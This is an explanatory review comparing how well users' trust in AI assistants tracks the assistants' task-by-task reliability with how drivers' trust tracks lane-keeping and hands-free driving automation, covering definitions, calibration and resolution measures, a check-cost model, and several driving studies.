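# Matching Users' Trust in AI Assistants to Their Reliability on Each Task, and the Comparison with Drivers' Trust in Automation

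## Trust, reliance and systems whose reliability varies

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an automated system and how well that system performs. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined it in cockpits, ships and factories, and later in cars that steer themselves for part of a journey. It now matters to users of AI assistants as well. An assistant can be almost always right on one kind of task and often wrong on another, so a single level of trust cannot suit both.

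In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues, 2020), drivers on a closed track in Germany read or typed tongue twisters on a phone while a lane-keeping system steered the car. They looked up from the screen more often when a curve was coming.

A person might ask a chatbot whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop 50 metres away and get the sensible answer "walk". Later the same person wants to wash the car, asks the same question about a car wash 50 metres away, and again gets "walk", which is useless because the car has to be there. The car wash question spread on social media in February 2026, and all four assistants in the original post recommended walking, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Most people would catch that mistake, but the paper also lists some that are easier to miss, such as recommending a nearby pharmacy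 that cannot fill the prescription or a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. A user who accepts both the coffee shop answer and the car wash answer trusts the chatbot equally on two kinds of question, although it is far less reliable on the second.

### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and between people and machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is the act of using the system's output or leaving the system in control, with or without checking. Reliability is how often the system performs correctly in a stated kind of situation or task.

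Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

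People tend to rely on what they trust, but they sometimes rely on systems they don't trust. When Morales-Alvarez and colleagues questioned their 13 drivers, 10 reported no trust in the lane-keeping system while typing on the phone, compared with 2 when they had no phone task. Yet the drivers looked at the road least often while typing. The experimenters had told them to type, so they had little choice, but people face similar pressure in ordinary life. In Lee and See's account, trust combines with workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system to form the intention to rely on it. A person short of time may use an answer they doubt. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of behaviour, or vice versa.

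### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways trust can fail to fit a system. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the system's reliability. Resolution is how closely differences in trust between situations follow differences in reliability. Lee and See use the broader term "capabilities" instead of reliability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capabilities produces only a small change in trust.

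Suppose an assistant answers 96 per cent of one kind of question correctly and 60 per cent of another, and people ask equal numbers of both. Anna expects it to be right 78 per cent of the time on both kinds. Her average is correct, but it doesn't help her choose which answers to check, and she overestimates the assistant by 18 points on the harder kind. Ben expects 76 per cent on the easier kind and 40 per cent on the harder. He judges the difference correctly but underestimates the assistant by 20 points on both, so he will reject many correct answers. Anna's problem is resolution and Ben's is calibration, so general advice to "trust it less" would make Ben's calibration worse without teaching Anna where the errors are.

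Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, trust reflects the capability of a particular function or mode, so a driver might trust a car's speed control but doubt its steering. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by outside conditions, such as the start of rain. A driver whose trust reflects only the car's long-run record has low temporal specificity, even if that record is accurate.

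People can, to some extent, match their trust to individual functions of a system. Lee and See report experiments with simulated industrial plants in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Those controllers were separate devices, whereas a chat assistant offers one text box for everything, so its users must work out where one function ends and another begins. The same line of research also found that trust falls gradually after a fault and takes time to recover after a repair. This lag may do little harm when a pump is wearing out, but it is poorly suited to a program whose reliability changes from one question to the next.

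Experience helps only if it is varied. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the range of situations met rather than by hours or kilometres. A driver who has watched a car hold its lane through a hundred wide motorway bends still has no experience of how it handles tight ones. Walker and colleagues add that limits which drivers read about but never meet on the road disappear from their mental model of the system.

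### Partial and conditional automation

The standard vocabulary for automated driving comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from 0 to 5, two of which matter here. At Level 2, partial automation, the system both steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road throughout, supervises the system and responds to whatever it misses. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task in normal operation. The driver may look away but must be ready to take over when the system signals, or when something in the car has obviously failed.

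Every Level 2 or Level 3 system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and visible lane markings. One system might be designed for motorways in fair weather. A Level 3 system has to monitor the limits of its domain and refuse to operate outside them. SAE International sets no such requirement for Level 2, so the driver may have to notice when conditions have become unsuitable.

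Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, enforces part of its domain by allowing hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways. Other limits are much harder for drivers to see. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid false alarms and sudden braking for signs or bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this limit, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The NTSB uses "overreliance" a little more broadly than the definition above, to cover both excess dependence on the system and failure to monitor it. That makes sense for a car, because a driver who has stopped watching has in effect already accepted the system's next error.

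### Language-model assistants

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which developers set by training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions, and release it as a chat assistant. The assistant writes its reply one piece at a time, each based on the text so far. Nothing in this process makes its accuracy follow the categories a user would sort questions into.

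Li and colleagues asked seven openly available models whether to walk or drive to a car wash or a coffee shop, and recorded the probabilities each assigned to "walk" and "drive" as the stated distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking to a coffee shop ought to fade with distance. Driving to a car wash is right at every distance, so a model that treated the need to bring the car as decisive would have produced a flat line. Instead, every model's preference for walking to the car wash followed much the same curve as for the coffee shop, lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven favoured walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A user who asked one of these six about a car wash 5 kilometres away would get the right answer, and could reasonably conclude that the assistant handles car-wash questions correctly.

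Performance also varies beyond this one puzzle. On a wider set of everyday questions, 14 models averaged 61.5 per cent when an object had to be at the destination, and between 82 and 93 per cent when the hidden obstacle was different, such as a service the shop does not offer. Li and colleagues also found errors in the opposite direction. They wrote pairs of questions in which a tiny edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", reverses the sensible choice. Depending on the model, models still chose the more cautious option in 12 to 39 per cent of trials after the edit had removed the reason for it, compared with 10 per cent for human raters.

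Assistants often fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that hid an impossibility among numbers and procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of them. Wu and colleagues had selected requests that make models fail, so this figure does not estimate everyday error. For cases where a model had identified the problem and gone ahead anyway, they removed the original task and asked again, and the model often produced the relevant common sense. Asking an assistant about a fact is therefore a weak test of whether it will apply that fact during a task. Later models may well have closed these particular gaps, which would change which tasks assistants do well without making it easier for users to tell which those are.

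Users may also share an assistant's blind spots. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes causal reasoning problems in which changing one word changes the right answer. People and language models failed on these problems in similar ways. A person who misses the word is unlikely to notice that the assistant missed it too.

The wording of a reply may not help either. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested whether features a user can see could separate a language model's confident wrong answers from its right ones. A classifier using only those features scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99 per cent and was nearly worthless as a guide to which answers were correct. Comparing five replies to the same question worked better, but a user normally sees only one. The study tested a single model that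 runs on Apple devices, and errors may be easier to spot in larger assistants' replies.

### Reliability or situational risk

A driver who looks up before a curve has noticed a cue, which is anything a user can take as a sign of reliability. It is harder to establish how the driver interpreted it. The driver may think the lane-keeping system is more likely to fail on a curve, which can be correct. The NTSB notes, for example, that both modes of BlueCruise have road-curvature requirements. Or the driver may be responding to situational risk, meaning how likely and how severe harm is, whoever or whatever is in control. Leaving the lane on a curve can be disastrous even when a person is steering, so someone with complete and unchanging trust in the system could still look up. Many drivers probably have both reasons at once.

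Morales-Alvarez and colleagues interpreted the glances as concern about how the system would handle the curve. They did not measure how often it erred on curves and on straights, so the glances could reflect either the system's reliability or the perceived risk of the curve. Theory does not settle the question, because Lee and See list perceived risk separately from trust among the influences on reliance, while Walker and colleagues count weather, light and road conditions among the influences on situational trust itself. Similarly, a chat user who double-checks a medical answer but accepts a travel answer without checking may be responding to the assistant's reliability on each topic or to the risk of acting on a wrong answer.

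Suppose users ask an assistant 100 questions, of which 50 look serious and 50 look trivial, and it gets 2 of the serious ones and 20 of the trivial ones wrong. A user who checks only the answers to the serious questions catches 2 errors and accepts 20. Checking only the trivial ones, where the assistant is less reliable, takes the same amount of work but catches 20 errors and misses 2. Being more careful when the risk seems higher therefore prevents overreliance only if the assistant also happens to make more errors on those questions.

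It is still rational to check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, and the 2 serious errors might do more harm than the other 20 together. That is a reason to weigh the stakes alongside reliability, but a user who has no idea where the assistant errs can weigh only the stakes, and must judge even those from appearances. An open highway lane at 70 mph looks easier than a winding road, so a driver who watches more closely only when the road looks hard will watch least at the speeds where BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow for a stopped car.

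## How to measure whether trust follows reliability

To compare trust with reliability, researchers need to measure both on the same scale. They can ask people what percentage of an assistant's answers to a certain kind of question will be right, then check what percentage are right. This allows an exact comparison but captures only part of trust, because it leaves out the harm a person could suffer.

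Suppose half the questions people ask an assistant are type A, where 95 per cent of its answers are right, and half are type B, where 60 per cent are right. Anna knows only the average, so she expects 77.5 per cent on both types. Ben sees the difference but is too pessimistic, so he expects 75 per cent on A and 40 per cent on B.

### The average gap

Let t be a person's trust in a situation, r the reliability there, and w the share of tasks that fall in that situation. Adding up over all situations (Σ) gives the average gap:

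average gap = Σ w(t − r)

A positive average gap means too much trust overall, and a negative one means too little. Ben's average gap is −20 points. Anna's is zero because her trust is 17.5 points too high on B and 17.5 points too low on A, and the two cancel. Averaging the absolute gaps instead, Σ w|t − r|, prevents this and gives 17.5 points for Anna and 20 for Ben.

Studies of language models often use a related measure, expected calibration error. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, computed it by sorting answers into bins according to how confident someone was in them:

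expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − share correct in the bin|

Calibration error can be measured for the model's own confidence or for that of a person judging its answers. All of Anna's judgements fall into one bin, where her confidence is 77.5 per cent and 77.5 per cent of the answers are right. Her calibration error is therefore zero, although her confidence is wrong for both types of task. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60 per cent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. Sorting the answers by type of task instead of by confidence would reveal Anna's mistake, provided the researcher already knows which types matter.

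### Resolution

One way to measure resolution is the correlation between trust and reliability across situations. With t̄ and r̄ as the averages of t and r:

correlation = Σ w(t − t̄)(r − r̄) / √[Σ w(t − t̄)² × Σ w(r − r̄)²]

It runs from −1, where trust falls steadily as reliability rises, to 1, where they rise together. It takes no account of how far trust moves. A person who expects 78 per cent on A and 77 per cent on B has a correlation of 1, yet this is exactly what Lee and See mean by poor resolution. The slope reveals it:

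slope = Σ w(t − t̄)(r − r̄) / Σ w(r − r̄)²

The slope is how many points trust rises for each extra point of reliability. It is 1 for Ben, 0 for Anna and about 0.03 for the person who expects 78 and 77.

The other common measure works on single answers. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the person trusted the right one more, with ties counting as half:

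AUC = (pairs with more trust in the right answer + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Anna scores 0.5, no better than guessing, because all her pairs are ties. Ben knows the exact difference between the types and scores 0.75, the best anyone could do here from the type alone. In about 41 per cent of pairs both answers come from the same type, so knowing the type doesn't help him choose between them. An AUC therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the person.

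| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in A and in B | 77.5% and 77.5% | 75% and 40% |
| Average gap | 0 | −20 points |
| Average gap, ignoring sign | 17.5 points | 20 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 20 points |
| Slope | 0 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Language models can have a problem like Ben's, but in the opposite direction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that, on the MMMU-Pro benchmark, the stated confidence of eight models was too high on average, by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 60 for another model. More confident answers were still generally more accurate.

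Even a well-calibrated model must withhold many right answers to avoid errors if it has weak resolution, meaning its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25 per cent of answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers too. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28 per cent of them. The researchers report that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

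### When reliability hardly varies

Resolution can be measured only if reliability differs between situations. If r is the same everywhere, the denominator of the slope formula is zero, so neither the slope nor the correlation is defined. For example, a driving system that makes no mistakes during an experiment has the same observed reliability on every road. Drivers may trust it less on some roads than on others, but the experiment cannot show whether those are the roads where it is more likely to fail.

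Very small differences in reliability cause nearly the same problem. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time on one type of task and 94 per cent on another, a researcher would need roughly 8,000 answers of each type to detect the difference dependably. If the rates were 95 and 60 per cent, around 20 of each would be enough. Users would need similar numbers, so they can't be expected to notice a one-point difference from their own experience. The AUC also becomes unstable when errors are rare, because with 2 wrong answers in 100, every pair it compares includes one of those two.

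The number of situations matters as well as the number of people. A correlation across nine driving scenarios has only nine data points, no matter how many drivers rate each scenario. If the scenarios were a random sample of driving, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.87.

### Overreliance and underreliance rates

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers count decisions:

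overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

Neither rate means much alone. Someone who accepts every answer has an underreliance rate of zero but an overreliance rate of 100 per cent. Someone who accepts 70 per cent of answers at random has an underreliance rate of 30 per cent and an overreliance rate of 70 per cent. Whenever the two rates add up to 100 per cent, the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so their acceptance shows no resolution.

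Published rates of overreliance and underreliance are often hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI. Thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. The formulas it lists for both rates divide by the number of decisions on which the person and the system first disagreed, so the result depends on how often the system errs. Suppose a person disagrees with a system on 100 yes-or-no questions and adopts the system's answer half the time, whether or not it is right. If the system is wrong in 10 of the disagreements, the overreliance rate is 5 per cent. If it is wrong in 40, the rate is 20 per cent, although the person's behaviour is the same. Dividing by the number of disagreements in which the system is wrong gives 50 per cent both times.

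Another pair of measures avoids this problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements by who was right at first and whether the person changed their mind, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

relative AI reliance = changes from a wrong answer to the system's right one / all cases where the person began wrong and the system was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against the system's wrong one / all cases where the person began right and the system was wrong

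These measures require the person to answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this design, but people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet. The measures also leave out all cases where the person and the system make the same mistake, which may be the hardest kind to catch.

All these rates assume that an answer is either right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language-model outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as accepting an error when a two-page reply contains one false sentence.

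Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether answers are right or wrong, because accepting a wrong answer can be the best decision given the information a person had. They also note that some experiments produce contradictory results. People do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests they rely on it too little, yet most of their losses come from accepting its wrong advice, which counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. Applying this to the assistant above requires knowing how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take.

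### When an answer is worth checking

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that always finds the error in time. Accepting the answer unchecked costs pL on average, and checking costs c whether the answer is right or wrong. Checking is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than c, or:

check when p > c/L

If an error costs 10 and a check costs 2, the threshold is 0.2. A person should check any answer with more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, which means type B (40 per cent) but not type A (5 per cent). The average costs per task are:

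| Policy | Type A tasks | Type B tasks | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only B | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Check everything | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Check nothing | 0.5 | 0.40 × 10 = 4 | 2.25 |
| Check only A | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |

Checking only A costs more than not checking at all, so effort spent on the wrong half of the tasks is worse than wasted.

Anna expects 22.5 per cent of answers to be wrong on either type, which is above the 20 per cent threshold for checking, so she checks everything at a cost of 2.00. Ben expects errors of 25 per cent on A and 60 per cent on B, so he checks everything too. If Ben learns that he is 20 points too pessimistic, he will stop checking A and his cost will fall to 1.25. A general correction can't help Anna in this way because she expects the same error rate on both types. If she is told to trust the assistant more, she will either keep checking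 everything or check nothing, which would raise her cost to 2.25.

The split proposed by Guo and colleagues shows that different checking habits cause different kinds of loss. A person who checks half of the answers at random has a loss of 2.125, which is 0.875 more than under the best policy. All of this excess is discrimination loss, because the person checks the right number of answers. A person who checks every answer loses 0.75 from relying too little. Even the best policy lets through every error on type A, which is 11 per cent of all the assistant's errors. The simple rate counts this as overreliance, but removing it would increase the total loss.

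Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a fraction d of errors, the threshold rises to c/(dL). In this example, a check that catches half of them is worth making only when p is above 0.4, so checking type B would merely break even.

The rule also separates two possible reasons for a driver to look up before a curve. The system may fail more often there, which raises p, or leaving the lane may be more dangerous there, which raises L. Either can raise pL above c. If L were 50 instead of 10 for some type A question, a check would be worthwhile at an error rate of 5 per cent, because 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Researchers therefore cannot infer from when people check that they know where the system fails, unless L and c stay the same across situations or the researchers measure them.

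### What makes a cue valid

Users rarely know p and have to infer it from cues. A cue is valid, as a sign of errors, if errors are more frequent when it is present than when it is absent:

validity = probability of error with the cue − probability of error without it

A hesitant tone is not a valid sign of error if the assistant uses it equally often for right and wrong answers. Likewise, a curve in the road can signal danger without signaling that a driving system is more likely to make an error.

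Suppose the assistant labels each question A or B and names the wrong type with probability e. A user checks whenever the label is B. On true type A questions the average cost is 0.5(1 − e) + 2e, and on true type B questions it is 2(1 − e) + 4e. With half of each:

mean cost = 1.25 + 1.75e

A perfect label gives 1.25, and a label that is wrong one time in five gives 1.60, which is still much better than the 2 from checking everything. If e is the label's error rate, following the label gives 1.25 + 1.75e, which reaches 2 at e ≈ 0.43. Above that rate, the user does better to ignore the label and check everything.

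A label that is wrong 45 per cent of the time still carries some information, but users can ignore it because it doesn't change which answers are worth checking. Among questions labelled A, the error probability is 0.05 + 0.35e, which reaches the threshold c/L of 20 per cent at e ≈ 0.43. Above that value of e, even the answers the label marks as safe are worth checking. A cue can improve decisions only if it moves the probability of error from one side of c/L to the other.

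Validity also depends on the mix of questions people ask. Suppose the label is still wrong one time in five, but 90 per cent of questions are now type A. Most questions labelled B are then mislabelled A questions, so only about 16 per cent of answers under that label are wrong, down from 33 per cent with an even mix. Checking is no longer worthwhile under either label. A cue that works well in an experiment with many difficult questions may therefore be of little use in ordinary conversation, and the reverse can also happen.

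### A model of uneven ability

The two-type example assumes that users can tell the types apart. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, studies what happens when they cannot. "Jagged" is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's word for ability that varies sharply between similar tasks.

The model places all tasks along a line. Each task has a correct answer, which is a number, and the answers change along the line as a random walk, so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers. The AI knows the exact answers at points scattered randomly along the line, with an average density λ. Between two known points it draws a straight line from one answer to the other. If a task lies at distances a and b from the nearest known points, the expected squared error is:

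error = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Using the AI is worth 1 − error/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error, and not using it is worth 0. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Users may know how good the AI is on average, but they cannot see where the gaps are.

Gans first shows that users meet more of the weak regions than a count of gaps would suggest. If a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long span, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. With randomly scattered points, the average error that users experience is 1/(3λ), twice what they would expect from a typical gap. An organisation that tests one task from each gap would underestimate the error by the same factor, and could adopt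 a system that leaves its workers worse off.

A user who cannot see the gaps should use the AI for everything if q is at least 1/(3λ), and otherwise not at all. A user who could see the error at each task would use the AI only where the error was below q, and would always gain something. Seeing the errors helps most when using the AI for everything would just break even. By Gans's formulas, the AI is then worth about 0.34 to the user who can see the errors, compared with 1 for a flawless AI, and that user would rely on it for about 61 per cent of tasks. Gans calls this user "calibrated", but the benefit comes from resolution, since Anna is calibrated on average and would gain nothing.

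More training adds known points and reduces the error everywhere, but the gaps between them stay just as uneven relative to their average length. Users could therefore see fewer and smaller mistakes each year and still be unable to predict where the next one will occur.

Gans's model also treats checking differently from the rule above. A check costs a fixed amount and shows the user how reliable the AI is on that task, but not whether the particular answer is right. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the average loss from using the AI blindly where the error exceeds q. In a brief extension, the user sees a noisy signal of the local error. As the noise grows, the benefit falls from that of knowing the local error exactly to that of using the AI blindly, much as the label loses its value when e rises.

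Users can also learn from experience. Gans supposes that they try the AI on a task, get an imperfect reading of its error, and apply what they learn to tasks they consider similar. If they always test where they are least certain, their greatest remaining uncertainty after t tests is at most proportional to γ/t, where γ measures how complicated the pattern of reliability could be. γ depends heavily on how many ways tasks can differ. Under one of the smoothness assumptions the paper allows, halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect and about 20 times as many if they differ in ten. A person who uses an assistant for one kind of form could therefore learn fairly soon where it is unreliable, while a person who asks it about everything might take far longer.

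This result sets an upper limit on uncertainty. It guarantees that a careful tester learns at least this fast, but it does not prove that nobody could learn faster, so Gans's description of it as "a speed limit on mastery" is too strong. Real users may well learn more slowly, since few of them deliberately test an assistant on the tasks they understand least.

Cautious users also face what Gans calls an abstention trap. They delegate only the tasks they believe are safe, so they get no evidence about the rest. If an update makes the AI reliable on a task they gave up on, they may never find out unless the task is similar to something they still use it for. This would look like underreliance, caused by a belief that was once correct.

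The paper does not fit its model to data. The model assumes that reliability changes gradually along the line, but with a real assistant, changing "couch" to "lamp" in a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even if two such questions lie far apart on the line, as Gans could argue, users who judge similarity by wording will apply their experience to the wrong tasks. The model also leaves out misleading cues, such as a confident tone, and assumes that users draw correct conclusions from what they believe.

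Gans's model keeps q the same for every task a user brings, which is its largest omission for the comparison with driving. Gans compares users with different tolerances, but no user finds some tasks more dangerous than others. On a real road, a single bend can change both the chance that the system fails and the harm a failure would do.

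## Test-track and on-road experiments with drivers

In a real car, drivers face both the system's errors and the dangers of the road, so their reactions are realistic but hard to interpret. Researchers cannot safely make the automation fail at high speed, and few count how often it fails on its own.

### Glances on a closed track

Morales-Alvarez and colleagues recruited 15 people with German driving licences and dropped two because their recordings were too noisy. The other 13, five women and eight men, drove a research car on a two-lane track without traffic. Each driver accelerated to 60 km/h, switched on lane keeping and let go of the wheel. Twenty seconds later, a sound told the driver to take over. Everyone did this with no other task, while reading aloud from a phone, and while typing on it. The phone had an English keyboard layout instead of a German one to make typing harder.

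A camera filmed the drivers. An observer then watched the recording and pressed a key whenever a driver's gaze moved between the phone and the road.

| Result for 13 drivers | No task | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks at the road | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a look | 0.61 s | 0.64 s | 0.46 s |
| Average time to put hands back on the wheel | 0.74 s | 1.03 s | 1.21 s |
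| Drivers who reported trusting the system | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The clearest result is that drivers took almost half a second longer to put their hands on the wheel when they had been writing. In that time, a car at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres. A driver with both hands on the wheel may still not understand what is happening on the road.

The looks are harder to interpret. The researchers counted a look each time a driver's gaze moved from the phone screen to the road, but a driver with no phone task has little reason to look at the screen. They also write that drivers without a task kept their eyes on the road, yet 4.8 looks of 0.61 seconds add up to only 3 seconds. The count must therefore mean something different in that condition, and only the reading and writing conditions can be safely compared.

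The same 13 people reported their trust in each condition, but the paper's statistical test treats each pair of conditions as 26 separate people. McNemar's test is the suitable one here because it is designed for repeated yes-or-no answers. With it, the difference between no task and writing is still significant at the usual 5 per cent level, whichever individuals changed their answers. The difference between no task and reading falls just short of significance at best, and the difference between reading and writing falls well short.

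Morales-Alvarez and colleagues conclude that road features determined drivers' trust. But they asked about trust for each task, not for each stretch of road, so this conclusion is based only on the drivers' glances. They show the rise in glances before the curve only in a graph and report no statistical test of it.

The researchers' interpretation of glances also conflicts with what drivers told them. When drivers looked up less while writing, the researchers took this as a sign of trust, although only three of the 13 drivers said they trusted the system. If few glances did not mean high trust in that case, many glances on a curve need not mean low trust. Trust affects how often drivers look up, but so does the difficulty of typing a tongue twister on an unfamiliar keyboard.

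Besides distrust of the steering and the danger of the curve itself, three other explanations fit the result:

- Drivers looked up from habit. People who steer by hand also take shorter looks away from the road on curves.
- They felt the car turn and looked up to see why.
- They were expecting the sound that told them to take over. Every run used the same track, so the curve may have come at a similar point in the 20 seconds each time.

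Repeating the drive with the same people steering by hand would have helped to show how much of the increase was habit. The researchers would also have needed to record the car's position in its lane to find out whether any distrust of the steering was justified.

### How well cars steer through curves

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, recorded lane position. They used more than 200 hours of driving in Florida and 80 hours contributed by drivers elsewhere, covering over 60 car models. On clear, nearly straight roads, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. On curves they drifted outwards, and they drifted further on sharper curves. In one sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 was 1.2 metres to the right of the centre. Wang and colleagues think the cause may be safety limits on how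 hard and how fast the system can turn the wheel. Skilled human drivers, by contrast, tend to move towards the inside of a bend before they need the room.

Drivers therefore have good reason to watch more closely on sharp curves. But the curve on the German track was gentle. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues call it slight and give a figure of about 850 metres, presumably its radius. At 60 km/h, people in a car on such a curve feel a sideways push of about a thirtieth of their weight. The line that Wang and colleagues fitted to their data implies only about 1 centimetre of extra drift at that radius, and in their predictive model the risk of large deviations rises markedly only below a radius of about 170 metres. A typical production car would probably have steered through the curve almost as well as along the straight. The research car may have done worse, but without measurements, the general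 unreliability of lane keeping on curves is weak evidence that drivers were responding to it here.

Drivers also use automation less on curves when they are free to choose. Hu, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, studied four cars on American interstates and freeways. In the two Volvos, the likelihood of using Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, was 74.6 per cent lower on the sharpest curves than on straight or nearly straight road. For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, the likelihood was 66.3 per cent lower in the same cars. Poor steering cannot explain the drop in the use of cruise control, because it does not steer. Drivers may dislike the speed at which it takes a bend, or they may want more control there. The figures also do not separate cases where drivers switched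 the system off from cases where it switched itself off.

### Trust in the situation and trust in the automation

A driver can be wary of a road without being wary of the car, so Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) asked about the two separately in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla on an 83-kilometre route near Delft and Rotterdam, sometimes by hand and sometimes with adaptive cruise control and steering support. The steering support guides the car towards the centre of the lane but cannot keep it in the lane without the driver's help. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked the driver to rate aloud their trust in the situation and, when the support was on, their trust in the automation.

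The route had a quiet highway, a busy highway with several interchanges, and a winding 80 km/h road with one narrow lane in each direction. Trust in the situation averaged 84.9 per cent on the quiet highway and 82.1 per cent on the busy one, a small but statistically significant difference. Trust in the situation on the winding road did not differ significantly from that on the quiet highway. Trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the three kinds of road (p = .408).

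With the support on, drivers rated their trust in the situation at 83.7 per cent and their trust in the automation at 75.4 per cent. Stapel and colleagues suggest the difference comes from drivers' confidence in themselves. Someone who expects to correct the steering in time can feel safe in a car that steers badly. The gap was widest on the winding road, at 11.4 points, and was not statistically significant on the busy highway.

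Trust in the situation can therefore change with the road while trust in the automation stays much the same. Counting glances, or asking drivers only how safe they feel, would not separate the two, so there is good reason to doubt that the glances on the German track measured trust in the lane-keeping system.

The Corolla's drivers may still have been sensitive to reliability, because the car's reliability may hardly have varied. Stapel and colleagues did not measure it directly, but they logged how often the driver's steering conflicted with the system's. This happened 3.1 times a minute, with no significant difference between kinds of road. Road type also did not affect how often the car intervened to stay in its lane. If the steering support worked about equally well on all three roads, the drivers were right to trust it equally. Steering conflicts are only a rough guide to reliability,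 though, since a driver can overrule a system that is working well.

The experiment also left out some of the hardest places for the system, because the researchers encouraged drivers not to use it on the roundabouts, which lie outside its operational design domain. Afterwards, drivers rated themselves less comfortable with using the system on roundabouts and in unstable traffic than on quiet or congested highways and winding roads. They could therefore recognise some unsuitable conditions, even though their trust ratings during the drive did not vary with the kind of road. Each rating in that comparison was also an average over many minutes. Trust did change from moment to moment, so it may have risen and fallen between bends without changing the average.

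Stapel and colleagues also examined whether drivers' foot position reflected their trust. While using cruise control, drivers had a foot on or above a pedal 65.8 per cent of the time. People who trusted the automation more tended to move their feet away more, but when an individual driver's trust changed, foot position did not change with it (r = −.02). Drivers kept their feet closer to the pedals on the quiet highway than on the busy one, although they trusted the automation less on the busy one. They almost always drove the quiet highway first, so they may just have wanted to stretch their legs by the time they reached the busy one. Foot position, like glances at the road, has too many possible causes to measure trust on its own.

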